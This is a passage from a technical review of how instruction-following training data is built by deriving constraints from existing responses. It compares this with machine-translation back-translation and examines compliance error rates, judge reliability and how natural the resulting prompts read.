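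Even a response that obeys its constraints may be worse because of them. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added bans, such as on commas or the word "the", to 40 prompts. The seven models tested obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time, but their answers became 14–48% less comprehensive in side-by-side comparisons. In a check of individual facts for three of the models, the constrained answers kept only about half of the facts in the unconstrained ones.

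The three models could do better under the same ban. When they answered freely and then rewrote the answer to obey it, they kept 59–96% of the original length, compared with 13–52% when the ban was in the prompt from the start. These models are small or old by current standards, so today's best teachers may lose less. But a filter that checks only compliance would miss the loss, and having a judge score each answer separately may not help much. In one comparison, separate scores fell by only 3.5%, while side-by-side ratings fell by 23%.

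Back-translation avoids this loss because the writer of the seed response was not trying to obey the ban. But it can still teach the model to write less. Suppose each sentence independently has a 60% chance of containing a comma. A three-sentence response then has no commas 6.4% of the time, and a ten-sentence response only 0.01% of the time. If both lengths are equally common among the seeds, three-sentence responses will be about 600 times as common as ten-sentence ones in examples with the constraint "no commas". By the formula above, the model should learn that avoiding commas means writing very little. A developer could reduce this effect by comparing only responses of similar length, or by also stating the length in the prompt.

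### The precedent in machine translation

Translation researchers compared similar methods years earlier. In forward translation, the reverse of back-translation, the source sentence is natural and a machine writes the target. This corresponds to forward generation, where the constrained prompt is the source and the response is the target.

Whether forward translation or back-translation scored better depended on the original language of the test sentences. Each test pair contains an original sentence and its human translation, and either side can be the original. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, trained French-to-English systems and scored the two cases separately. For sentences originally in French, a system trained with forward-translated data had the highest BLEU score in five of six test years, and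 back-translation scored below the baseline in all six. For sentences originally in English, back-translation scored highest every year, three to six points above the baseline, and forward translation didn't help.

Human judgements were more consistent. Four native English speakers rated fluency from 1 to 5. For sentences originally in French, the back-translation system averaged 4.05, the baseline 3.87 and the forward system 3.60. The order was the same for sentences originally in English. Ratings for accuracy of meaning differed much less.

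Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, found the same disagreement between BLEU scores and human judgments in four translation directions. Back-translation added 5.7 to 10.1 BLEU points when the target side was the original text, and had little effect or lowered the score when the source side was. Professional translators preferred its output in both cases. Edunov and colleagues attribute the preference to more fluent output, which does not raise BLEU scores when the reference is a translation.

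A benchmark that derives its constraints from existing responses resembles back-translated training data, so it may favour models trained on such data. Human judgements are a useful check on both the benchmark and the training data.

Bogoychev and Sennrich also found that forward translation depended more than back-translation on the quality of the system producing the data. In Estonian-to-English translation, producing the forward data with a system that scored two points higher improved the final model by 3.2 points. For back-translation, a system that scored six points higher improved it by 4.7. This fits the idea that errors do more harm in the text a model learns to write than in the text it reads.

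### Tags, and where the comparison breaks down

Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, showed that adding noise to back-translated source sentences improves results mainly by helping the model recognise synthetic data. Earlier researchers had found the improvement but attributed it to the extra variety. A special tag at the start of each synthetic sentence worked as well as noise or better. In English-to-French translation, ordinary back-translation reduced the average BLEU score from 32.8 to 29.2, but tagged back-translation raised it to 34.1.

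*Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) interprets the tag differently, as marking pairs whose target side is original text. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) tested several tagging schemes in a large multilingual system.

Tags are less obviously useful for constraints than for translation. A translation model can learn the task users want from untagged human pairs and treat the tagged synthetic pairs as a separate kind of data. When Caswell and colleagues tagged real test sentences, the score fell by 2.9 points. With constraints, the synthetic prompts may be the main source of training on the task. If a tag, or just a recognisable list of seven constraints, sets those prompts apart, the model may follow constraints less well in an ordinary message.

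An error can also do more harm in a constraint than in a source sentence used to train a translation model. Caswell and colleagues dropped, blanked and reordered words in every source sentence of an English–German training set, and the model lost only 2.5 BLEU points on normal sentences. A damaged source sentence still conveys most of the meaning of its translation. But dropping "not" from "do not use tables" reverses the constraint, and a response that nearly satisfies a constraint gets no partial credit.

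The advantage of natural target text is also weaker here. People wrote the target sentences used for back-translation in the translation experiments, and they wrote the responses in Suri. But models wrote most of the responses in CRAB's source datasets, and those responses keep the models' habits.

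## Checks of whether the responses really satisfy the constraints

A back-translated constraint should be true of its response because a script or model derived it from that response. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RECAST* that such constraints are sure to be achievable. That holds only if the script or model described the response correctly, and researchers have rarely measured how often it does.

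### What readers found in Suri and CRAB

Pham and colleagues had three freelance annotators read 30 of Suri's texts alongside their prompts. For each constraint, the annotators highlighted the passages that supported it, then decided whether the text satisfied it fully, partly or not at all. On average, they judged that the texts fully satisfied 87% of the constraints and partly satisfied the rest. Each prompt had about ten constraints, so the texts only partly satisfied roughly 40 of the 300.

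The annotators hardly agreed on which constraints were not fully satisfied. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.1, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Part of the reason is that most of the labels were the same. Two annotators who each marked a random 87% of the constraints as fully satisfied would agree 77% of the time, and an alpha of 0.1 raises that only to about 80%. Most disagreements were about full versus partial compliance, and none were between "fully" and "not at all". The 87% is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for the sample, but the labels don't reliably show which constraints are faulty.

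One of the researchers also reviewed 50 of the deliberately false constraints and confirmed that the edits were small and contradicted the originals. This review compared each false constraint with its original, so it would not reveal originals that were already wrong about the text.

For CRAB, Qi and colleagues reviewed 50 prompt–response pairs with their constraints and reported "minimal noise and high compliance", but gave no error rate. Even if they had found no errors, up to 6% of the examples could still contain one (at 95% confidence).

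However, at least two of the 16 constraints in the paper's Rubik's Cube example, the 15-character rule and the 10-move limit, are false. One example can't establish an error rate, and CRAB's final sampling step would drop some of these constraints. But the pipeline generated a constraint on characters per word, like the 15-character rule, for 21.4% of the examples. If all of these had the same fault, about a fifth of the dataset had a false constraint before sampling.

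### RECAST's 90.1%

Guo and colleagues used extract-and-regenerate. They derived constraints from the responses in an existing instruction-following dataset, had models add them to the prompts, and then replaced the responses with new ones. The resulting 29,939 examples average 13.4 constraints, of which models generated 8.6 and scripts 4.8.

A model filtered the judged constraints, removing any that the seed response did not satisfy. The researchers report that human experts agreed with the filter 90.1% of the time. According to their appendix, however, the experts checked whether the responses really violated the constraints that the filter had removed, so the figure measures how often the filter was right to reject a constraint, not how many false constraints it kept.

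Suppose a model proposes 1,000 constraints and the filter removes 100, of which 90 are false. Experts checking the removals would agree with 90% of them. If the original list contained 100 false constraints, 10 of the 900 that remain are false, or about 1%. If it contained 150, 60 of the 900 are false, or nearly 7%. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so the experts would also have to check a sample of the constraints that the filter kept to tell them apart.

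The check on the new responses has a similar gap. Four models each responded to every prompt and then ranked all four responses. Human experts chose the same winner as the models 95.7% of the time, but the best of four responses can still violate several constraints.

### How errors add up

If each of n constraints is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, all of them are correct with probability pⁿ. Errors may not be independent, since a teacher model that misreads a response could get several constraints wrong at once. The table therefore also shows the lowest and highest possible shares of fully correct prompts. The lowest occurs when errors are spread over as many prompts as possible, and the highest when they are concentrated in as few as possible.

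| Correct per constraint | Constraints per prompt | All correct, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7 | 87% | 86% | 98% |
| 95% | 7 | 70% | 65% | 95% |
| 87% | 10 | 25% | 0% | 87% |
| 90% | 13 | 25% | 0% | 90% |

The first two rows use about the same number of constraints as CRAB, and the third uses Suri's figures. The last row has about as many constraints as RECAST, but its 90% is illustrative because the true error rate is unknown.

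When errors are rare, the independence assumption makes little difference to the lower end of the range, but with Suri's figures it matters a great deal. The published averages are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 87% of the prompts being fully correct.

Full compliance is also a strict standard. If one of an example's seven constraints is false, a model can still learn from the other six, and many of the constraints that Suri's responses failed to meet fully were partly met. If a prompt asks for a cliffhanger at the end of every chapter and the story has one in most chapters, the model still learns something useful about cliffhangers, although it also learns to treat "every" as "most".

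### Counted and judged constraints

Compliance can be exact for anything a program can count, because the developer can run a checker on each finished prompt and response and discard any pair that fails. A correct checker, written separately from the script that derived the constraint, would have caught CRAB's 15-character rule. Guo and colleagues gave each of their rule-checked constraints a validation function for this purpose.

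This still requires a definition of what to count. One constraint in CRAB's printed example requires three paragraphs. The response has three paragraphs of ordinary prose, but also a separate line of cube moves and a numbered list, so it satisfies the constraint only if those don't count. The wording of a constraint can also be vague. One of RECAST's length templates specifies "about" a given number of words, "plus or minus 20%", while others specify only "around" that number. If the number is 100, a response of 118 words satisfies the first template, but whether it satisfies the others depends on a tolerance that the prompt doesn't state.

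Judged constraints have no such exact test. People can disagree about whether a response is "friendly", and no checker can be more accurate than the standard used to assess it. The developer can reduce the problem by choosing constraints with a clearer test, such as "address the reader directly" instead of "use an engaging tone", although the clearer constraint covers only part of what the user may want.

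### Errors from rewriting constraints as prose

Rewriting a list of constraints as prose can change a constraint so that the response no longer satisfies it. In the pan example, "give the steps in order" could become "number the steps", but the response doesn't number them. "Mention oil and rust" could become "explain how oil prevents rust", which the response doesn't do.

RECAST's rewriting prompt contains an example of this kind of change. The original instruction asks for a summary "in 300 words", and the extracted constraints are a length of 200–400 words and a professional tone. The sample answer keeps "in 300 words" and adds only the tone, so a seed response of 220 words would satisfy the extracted length constraint but not the finished prompt. Another example asks for a poem that is both a haiku and at least 20 lines long, though a haiku normally has three lines.

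The next step was unlikely to catch such errors. Four models ranked the rewritten prompts, and the paper's main text lists completeness of the constraints as one of the criteria. But the ranking prompt in the appendix mentions only clarity and fluency and doesn't include the list of constraints, so a model using it couldn't check whether a rewrite had dropped or changed one. Human experts agreed with the models' choice of the best rewrite 94.6% of the time, but they also used only clarity and fluency as criteria.

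Models trained on the rewritten prompts and original responses performed poorly, which Guo and colleagues attribute to mismatches between prompt and response. Checking each response directly against the rewritten prompt could catch such mismatches.

### Can models judge single constraints?

Most of these checks would need a model as judge, since reading thousands of examples by hand is expensive. Model judges did poorly on long texts in 2024. Pham and colleagues gave three models one constraint at a time, with a text from a model they had trained on Suri. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict of three human annotators 39% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 24% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 13%. Gemini refused to give a verdict in 39% of cases. Most of Claude's disagreements with the annotators, 63% of all its cases, were about whether the text complied fully or partially.

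These figures don't cleanly measure the judges' ability, because the human labels were also unreliable. In a related evaluation of texts by the same model, the annotators agreed no more often than chance would predict. They marked 67% of the constraints as fully satisfied, so a judge that answered "yes" every time might well have scored higher than GPT-4o. The texts were also about 4,000 words long, much longer than typical chatbot answers.

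Judges have done better on shorter texts. For example, GPT-4 reached 88% agreement with human experts on FollowBench. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored compliance with each constraint in a separate prompt, and its agreement with human experts was 0.82. It judged only constraints on meaning and on business or legal requirements, while programs checked the simpler ones.

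*SEQUOR* tested four newer judges, including Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.7. It paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 write two answers for each pair, one meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it. It concluded that models can judge compliance reliably.

That test is probably easier than checking back-translated data. A model told to violate "use a friendly tone" is likely to write something plainly unfriendly, but a false back-translated constraint is often nearly true, like "explain the reason for every step" in the pan example. A better test would use constraints that a teacher model proposed and that people carefully labeled one by one.

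Other researchers are less confident. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) and *RubricEval* (2026), both benchmarks for judges of individual requirements, describe the reliability of such judgments as underexplored. *MCJudgeBench* also tests whether verdicts remain stable when the evaluation prompt or the form of the response changes in ways that shouldn't matter. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of model judges in general, cites evidence that they often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one they were given.

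Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In *UNSPECIFIC*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly identical average scores to many sets of articles. *UNSPECIFIC* treats this as a sign that the smaller model is reliable, but two judges can have the same average while disagreeing about individual constraints, and models from the same company may share the same mistakes. The averages also differed for some sets. For one set of news articles by the model LFM2 24B, Sonnet marked 71.6% of the constraints as satisfied, Haiku 65.4% and GPT-5 Nano 57.5%.

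An imperfect judge can still be a useful filter. Suppose 90% of the proposed constraints are true, and the judge keeps 95% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 constraints, it keeps 855 true and 20 false, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%. If errors are independent, the share of seven-constraint prompts that are entirely correct rises from 48% to 85%. A strict judge makes sense because wrongly rejecting a true constraint does little harm, since the response usually has other properties to describe.

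The gain depends on the judge catching errors the teacher model made. A different model, or one that must quote the passage supporting each constraint, should do this better than a teacher that rechecks its own work, as CRAB's does.

### How often do leading models break constraints?

Forward generation also produces errors, and the comparison depends on how well current teacher models follow instructions. *UNSPECIFIC* reports some of the most recent figures. Models wrote articles of about 500 words under 39 constraints derived from existing texts. Before the models wrote, a revision step made the trivially satisfied constraints harder. The averages below cover news, stories and blogs, with constraints derived from either one text or two similar ones. Each is the mean of two model judges' scores.

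| Model | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83–92% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79–95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72–86% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 69–86% |
| Llama-3 8B | 34–51% |

The two best models thus broke between 5% and 21% of the constraints, and they satisfied some of the others only superficially. If failures were independent, a model that satisfied 90% of the constraints would satisfy all 39 in fewer than 2% of its articles, and one that satisfied 95% would do so in 14% of them.

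RECAST-Test, the benchmark that Guo and colleagues built from their dataset, measures full compliance directly. Each task appears with 5 constraints, then with 10, 15 and finally all of those available, and each level includes the constraints from the one before. Programs check the countable constraints and GPT-4o judges the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall results of the models tested:

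| Constraints | All judged constraints satisfied | All rule-checked constraints satisfied | All constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.5% | 25.5% | 22% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 21% | 19% |
| 15 | 79% | 16.5% | 13% |
| All | 68.5% | 20% | 13.5% |

Qwen3-235B did slightly better with 5 constraints, at 25%. The paper reports an "average satisfaction rate" of 39.75% for Gemini, but this averages all three columns. Gemini's average for full compliance is about 17%.

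Some of these failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. With 5 constraints, the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct satisfied all the rule-checked ones 18.5% of the time, only seven points behind Gemini. A gap this small between models of such different strength suggests that many of the rules were nearly impossible to follow, or that the rewritten prompts didn't state them properly. The results across levels also suggest this. If failures were independent, Gemini's results would imply that it satisfied 74% of the constraints in the five-constraint prompts but 87% in the fifteen-constraint ones. More likely, a few constraints fail almost every time, and they stay in the prompt at every level.

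If the results are even roughly right, most of the new responses in RECAST's training data probably break at least one constraint. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two of the four models that wrote those responses, fully complied with only 10.5% and 11.5% of the ten-constraint prompts. Four independent attempts with an 11% chance each would produce at least one fully compliant response 37% of the time, and that response would still have to win the vote.

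### Are teacher models still too weak?

Qi and colleagues argued for back-translation on the grounds that the teachers available in 2024 were weak. That argument is now much less convincing for short lists of constraints. If a teacher satisfies 95% of constraints and its failures are independent, it will satisfy every constraint in a three-constraint prompt 86% of the time, and the developer can discard the other responses.

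Long lists of constraints were still difficult for the models of 2025. At 90% per constraint, a teacher would need about three attempts on average to satisfy ten constraints, and about 60 to satisfy 39. At 95%, it would need fewer than two attempts for ten and about seven for 39. If the developer can recognise a compliant response, the problem is then mostly the cost of repeated attempts. These figures probably understate what is possible now. *UNSPECIFIC* left out expensive models such as GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 for budget reasons, and the models on RECAST-Test are older still.

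Better models help back-translation too, since they should describe responses more accurately. But the existing checks don't show that back-translation produces more accurate data than a good current teacher writing to order. Suri's 87% is within the 83–92% range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing to order. The figures come from different tasks. Suri's annotators could also choose "partly", while the judges in *UNSPECIFIC* could answer only yes or no. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same tasks with the same number of constraints, and have the same people check the results.

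## Human judgements of whether the prompts read like real requests

A constraint can describe its response perfectly and still be one that no user would set. For example, one of Suri's constraints asks for an impressionist painting with a leopard, and checking compliance cannot show whether anyone would want that. Researchers have studied naturalness, how closely prompts resemble real users' requests, by collecting real requests and having people compare synthetic constraints with human-written ones.

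### What users ask for

For *WildIFEval*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) took constrained requests from a public set of a million conversations between people and chatbots. They kept the first message of each conversation and removed those that were not in English, involved code or contained toxic language. They then used a model to classify whether each remaining message set constraints, and kept only the 10% with the most confident classifications. They used another model to split each request into a task and a list of constraints. The first release had 11,813 requests with an average of 3.25 constraints each. A revision later in 2025 has 7,523, with the same average.

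That average is probably too high for requests in general because the filter favours messages that clearly set constraints, but Lior and colleagues also removed the few requests with more than eight, which lowers it. Either way, back-translated prompts have more constraints, averaging about seven in CRAB and ten in Suri. In WildIFEval, some of the requests with many constraints were attempts to trick the model into producing things it shouldn't.

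Lior and colleagues sorted the constraints into eight types. For each type, the table gives an example, from either the dataset or the prompt they used for sorting, and lists the roughly corresponding types in CRAB.

| Type | Example | Closest types in CRAB |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Mention the puppy's black spots | Keywords, morphological, punctuation |
| Focus or emphasis | Focus on the economic impact of a policy | Semantic elements, hierarchical instructions |
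| Style and tone | Keep the tone informal | Writing style, literary devices, grammatical structure |
| Persona and role | Act as a yoga coach | Situation, in part |
| Length | 16 lines | Length and the other counts |
| Format and structure | Give each restaurant's name, then its description | Output format, paragraphs, headers, lists |
| Editing | Change 75% of the words | None |
| Ensure quality | Make sure the answer is not biased | None |

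The two most common types of constraint are "include or avoid" and "focus or emphasis", so users mostly constrain content. Suri has many content constraints, which makes it closer to this pattern than CRAB, whose pipeline proposed a grammatical structure and a literary device for nearly every example. CRAB's list of types came from real conversations, but how often each type appears depends on what the teacher model found in the responses.

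Editing constraints are hard to back-translate because they relate the response to a text the user supplied. A teacher model that sees only the response can't detect, for example, that the response changed 75% of the words in the user's text. A filter for trivially satisfied constraints would remove requests for quality, such as accuracy and lack of bias, because most chatbots try to meet them without being told, even though real users make these requests.

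Users also combine some constraints more often than others. A persona often comes with a style or tone, but rarely with a constraint on length or format. CRAB's pipeline samples constraints one by one from a shuffled list, so it does not reproduce these patterns. A developer could instead copy the combinations found in real requests.

Users in the published examples also ask for round numbers of words (100, 150 or 300), while a script that draws its limits at random may produce a request for more than 53 but fewer than 91. Rounding these limits outward, to 50 and 100, would make the request more natural, and the response would still satisfy it.

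A prompt with a dozen constraints would be unusual in a chat but is realistic for an AI agent. *SEIF* (2026) describes AgentIF, a benchmark with 707 instructions from 50 real AI agent applications. The instructions average 11.9 constraints and 1,723 words, and cover tool use and safety requirements, among other things. *ComplexIF* (2026) adds that real requests often mix constraints on format with constraints on meaning, which suits back-translation with both scripts and models.

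Forward generation can also produce constraints that don't read like real requests. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of new rule-checked constraints, acknowledges that they "might sometimes seem unnatural or contrived". Many constraints that users set have no simple test, so a developer who wants only rule-checked constraints has to leave them out.

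### Forward generation from real prompts

*UltraIF* (An, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) is a forward method that learns its constraints from users. A model splits prompts from ShareGPT into parts. For example, "In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books" becomes a simple request ("Recommend me ten Chinese books"), a constraint ("In Shakespeare's tone") and a question for checking responses ("Is the response written in Shakespeare's tone?").

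This produced about 200,000 training pairs. An and colleagues used them to train a "composer", a small model that does the reverse, turning a simple request into a fuller prompt of the kind a user might have sent and adding a checking question. They then applied it to new requests, adding constraints over several rounds. A teacher model wrote several responses to each finished prompt, and they used the checking questions to filter out the failures.

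The composer learns which constraints users attach to a task, p(c | x), whereas the describer's distribution, q(c | x, y), also depends on the response.

When An and colleagues used UltraIF to make data for supervised fine-tuning, 85% of it passed their filter, compared with 20% for AutoIF, an earlier forward method with handcrafted constraints that code can verify. The gap may partly come from the filters, because UltraIF uses a language model's judgement and AutoIF requires the response to pass a programmatic check.

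An and colleagues also left out the usual check that an added constraint suits the request, reasoning that the composer's constraints already match those of real users. That is plausible for a single constraint, but after three rounds the prompt may contain a combination that nobody would ask for. Their main evidence is benchmark scores, which don't measure how realistic the prompts are.

### Constraints that copy the source text

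*UNSPECIFIC* directly tests whether back-translated constraints sound natural. It starts from what Sharma, Kaur and colleagues call the copy-and-paste shortcut, in which the teacher model copies a phrase from the source into a constraint and the tested model pastes it into its answer.

The article about student walkouts in Alaska, for example, also yields a constraint that the writer name the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organiser. The constraint from a blog post about adding images to a WordPress site names WordPress and its Media Library. The constraint from a story in which fine china and scented candles clatter to the floor requires broken fine china and scented candles.

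If enough constraints contain phrases from the response, a model could nearly reconstruct it by reordering them and adding transitions. This makes a benchmark too easy. It could also affect training, since the model can reduce its loss by learning to copy those phrases. But copying is sometimes appropriate, such as when a user asks for a particular organisation to be named.

The researchers tried to make the constraints more general by deriving them from two articles at once. For each source article, they searched for the most similar other article, excluding near-duplicates, and had GPT-4.1 Mini list constraints that both satisfied. The constraint that had named the Alaskan association then required the involvement of "student government or community groups", and "a website" replaced WordPress.

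Instructions alone worked less well. The model still used the association's name, even though the prompt for single articles included an instruction to avoid proper nouns. Asking for general constraints helped somewhat. The researchers used a model to score how similar each constraint was in meaning to the closest sentence in the source. The average score was 0.546 for ordinary constraints from one article, 0.514 with the added instruction to write general ones, and 0.487 for constraints from two articles.

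General constraints aren't necessarily more natural, though. *UNSPECIFIC* assumes that users rarely have a clear idea of the details they want. One user in WildIFEval asked for a poem about a nervous puppy that mentioned his black spots and included at least two lines of dialogue from his new family. Those details are as specific as the fine china. They seem natural because the user plausibly has a particular puppy in mind, whereas someone who wants a story about a prince is less likely to have planned which objects will break.

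### What the judges preferred

The human comparison used 25 news-writing tasks per method, each with 39 constraints. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote their own constraints for the tasks, with copying and pasting disabled. Two judges with master's degrees in computer science then saw a task with one human-written and one synthetic constraint, and chose the more natural one or called it a tie.

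The comparison covered four kinds of synthetic constraint. For one kind, GPT-4.1 Mini made all the constraints harder. For another, it replaced only the easy ones, meaning those already satisfied by an article written without any constraints.

| Synthetic constraints from | Human-written preferred | Tie | Synthetic preferred | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 59% | 5% | 36% | −23 |
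| Two articles | 40% | 14% | 46% | +6 |
| Two articles, all hardened | 48% | 3% | 49% | +1 |
| Two articles, easy ones hardened | 41% | 11% | 48% | +7 |

Judges found that prompts with human-written constraints read clearly more like real requests than prompts with constraints back-translated from one article. Deriving constraints from two articles accounted for nearly all the improvement over this ordinary method, and making the easy constraints harder barely changed the result.

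The sample is small. If each method received 50 independent votes, 25 from each judge, the 95% margin of error on the 30-point improvement would be about ±37 points. But 50 votes would give only even percentages, and some of the reported ones aren't even. With 100 votes per method, which would fit the reported percentages, the margin would be about ±26 points. The differences among the three versions with two articles are far too small to distinguish from chance.

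The judges also often disagreed, making the same choice in only 60% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, was 0.31, which implies that they would have agreed about 42% of the time by chance. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since people want different things from an article.

The task also became vaguer when it had to fit two articles, and the workers wrote separate constraints for the vaguer version. The synthetic constraints were therefore compared with different human-written constraints in the two conditions, and part of the improvement could come from the human-written ones being weaker.

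The wording of the question also matters, because the printed instructions for rating naturalness reserve the top score for a constraint that the rater would "almost always include" in a good response. This favours properties that most good responses already have, and constraints requiring those properties are usually trivial to satisfy. Making the easy constraints harder didn't lower the naturalness score, so the wording may not have affected the result much. Still, raters following these instructions judge what belongs in a good article, which is different from judging what a user would type.

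Most importantly, the judges compared single constraints and never saw a whole prompt, whereas the models received 39 constraints at once. At ten words each, the constraints would total 390 words, nearly as many as the requested 500-word article. Each constraint could be natural even if no user would write the whole prompt. RECAST's votes on rewritten prompts relied on fluency, which is different from whether a prompt reads like a real request.

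### Compliance in the article and in its summary

Constraints drawn from two articles, with the easy ones made more difficult, were also harder to satisfy than ordinary back-translated ones. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, GPT-5 Mini's compliance fell from 89.7% to 78.2%, and the much weaker Llama-3 8B's fell from 50.7% to 38.1%.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 Mini summarise each article to a quarter of its length and checked the same constraints against the summary. The idea is that a summary keeps what is central to the article and drops what the model added only to satisfy a constraint. A story that ends abruptly with "this story has a happy ending" might satisfy a request for a happy ending, but that sentence would probably not appear in the summary.

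| Constraints from | GPT-5 Mini, article | GPT-5 Mini, summary | Llama-3 8B, article | Llama-3 8B, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 89.7% | 48.4% | 50.7% | 15.2% |
| One article, easy ones hardened | 77.5% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 9.4% |
| Two articles | 95.1% | 65.7% | 57.9% | 27.7% |
| Two articles, all hardened | 71.8% | 41.0% | 27.6% | 8.2% |
| Two articles, easy ones hardened | 78.2% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 10.6% |

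Using two articles made the constraints easier, and all of the extra difficulty came from hardening. Among the hardened sets, constraints from two articles were about as difficult as those from one, but GPT-5 Mini's summaries satisfied more of them (46.5%, compared with 35.5% for one article). This supports the claim that a strong model can build general constraints into the main content more easily.

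Failing the summary test doesn't prove that compliance was superficial, however. A poem can mention a puppy's black spots as the user wanted, and a summary of the poem can reasonably leave them out. Many style constraints would disappear in the same way. A summary of about 125 words also has room for only about three words on each of 39 constraints.

An appendix to *UNSPECIFIC* tests the effect of length by having models write 125-word articles directly from the constraints. The next table compares these with the full articles and their summaries for local news, short stories and blog posts. All the constraints come from sets in which the easy ones were made harder.

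| Domain and source | GPT-5 Mini, full | GPT-5 Mini, summary | GPT-5 Mini, written short | Llama-3 8B, full | Llama-3 8B, summary | Llama-3 8B, written short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, one article | 78.8% | 29.3% | 37.1% | 31.2% | 6.5% | 21.2% |
| News, two articles | 80.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 33.1% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Stories, one article | 94.6% | 56.2% | 63.9% | 41.9% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
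| Stories, two articles | 95.6% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 49.5% | 27.8% | 42.5% |
| Blogs, one article | 83.2% | 40.1% | 40.8% | 32.2% | 18.4% | 19.9% |
| Blogs, two articles | 83.7% | 54.4% | 54.9% | 39.9% | 25.5% | 27.9% |

For GPT-5 Mini, length alone could explain at least 80% of the fall in compliance in every row. On news with constraints from one article, for example, compliance is 49.5 points lower in the summaries than in the full articles, and 41.7 points lower in articles written short. Superficial compliance could therefore account for at most eight points in any row. For Llama-3 8B, the remaining gap is about 15 points for news and stories, but only one or two points for blogs.

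This control has two faults, which would bias the results in opposite directions. A model writing a short article is given the constraints and can fit its content to them, while the summariser isn't given them, which would exaggerate superficial compliance. But short articles can also satisfy constraints superficially, which would hide some of it. The evidence for superficial compliance is therefore reasonable for the weak model on news and stories, and thin for GPT-5 Mini.

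The benchmark built with this method covers nine models. On average, 28% of satisfied constraints still held in the summaries for news, compared with 63% for blogs. The researchers suggest that news contains more facts, which tend to appear in the details. The low figure for news therefore seems to reflect the genre more than a failure to follow instructions.

Scores on the summaries also depend heavily on the judge. For news articles by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with constraints from one article, three model judges scored compliance at 89% to 90% in the full articles. For the summaries, the two Claude judges gave 24% and 27%, but GPT-5 Nano gave 7.5%. A developer who used this measure to filter data or reward a model would need to determine which judge is right.

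The source of the constraints can change how models compare. The open models LFM2 24B and Gemma-3n E4B both satisfied about 57% of the blog constraints derived from one article, but LFM2 satisfied 70% of those derived from two articles and Gemma 56%. A benchmark made only of the specific, single-article constraints would have shown no difference.

### General constraints are often too easy

To find trivially satisfied constraints, the researchers had GPT-4.1 Mini write an article from the task alone and checked which constraints the article met.

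| Constraints met without being seen | News | Stories | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one article | 23% | 30% | 19% |
| From two articles | 53% | 61% | 54% |

The constraints that seemed more natural were thus also much more likely to be met by chance, and such constraints teach a model little. Almost any report would meet one of the shared news constraints, "Include detailed accounts of the middle portion of events". For the story about the prince's chambers, the shared constraint replaces the broken china with a requirement to begin by establishing the setting, which a great many stories do.

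One sample article gives only a rough measure of how difficult a constraint is. A constraint that 70% of responses would meet has a 30% chance of appearing difficult. Sampling many responses, as SEQUOR does, is slower but much more reliable.

Hardening also creates a problem for anyone who wants to train on the source article. The prompt for this step includes the task, the constraints, the sample article and the results of the check, but not the source article. A replacement constraint therefore may not be true of the source article, and may contradict another constraint, as the researchers acknowledge. The method is then partly forward generation, and the resulting prompt needs a new response.

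Dropping the easy constraints would avoid this. For news, it would leave about 18 of the 39 constraints derived from two articles, still far more than most users would set. If the model read the articles correctly, both satisfy these constraints, so a developer could use both as responses to the same prompt. For chatbot data, the second text could be another response to the original request.

### Do unnatural prompts harm the trained model?

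*UNSPECIFIC* doesn't train a model on its constraints, so it can't show whether more natural constraints produce a better model. Other experiments provide indirect evidence.

*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts from real users with prompts from Magpie, a family of datasets in which a model writes both the user's message and the response. The real prompts came from the same million conversations as WildIFEval. In two of the comparisons, the datasets were the same size and the same teacher model wrote the responses to both kinds of prompt. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset and scored it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 rates from 1 to 10.

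| Teacher model | Examples | Score with model-written prompts | Score with human-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

Differences of 0.6 to 0.7 points are well above the variation of about 0.1 between repeated runs of the evaluation. But real prompts differ from Magpie's in topic and difficulty as well as naturalness. Ma and colleagues also selected the highest-scoring examples from a pool of about 450,000 to match the dataset sizes, so for the smaller dataset they used only the top 11%. And MT-Bench measures general quality, with little emphasis on explicit constraints.

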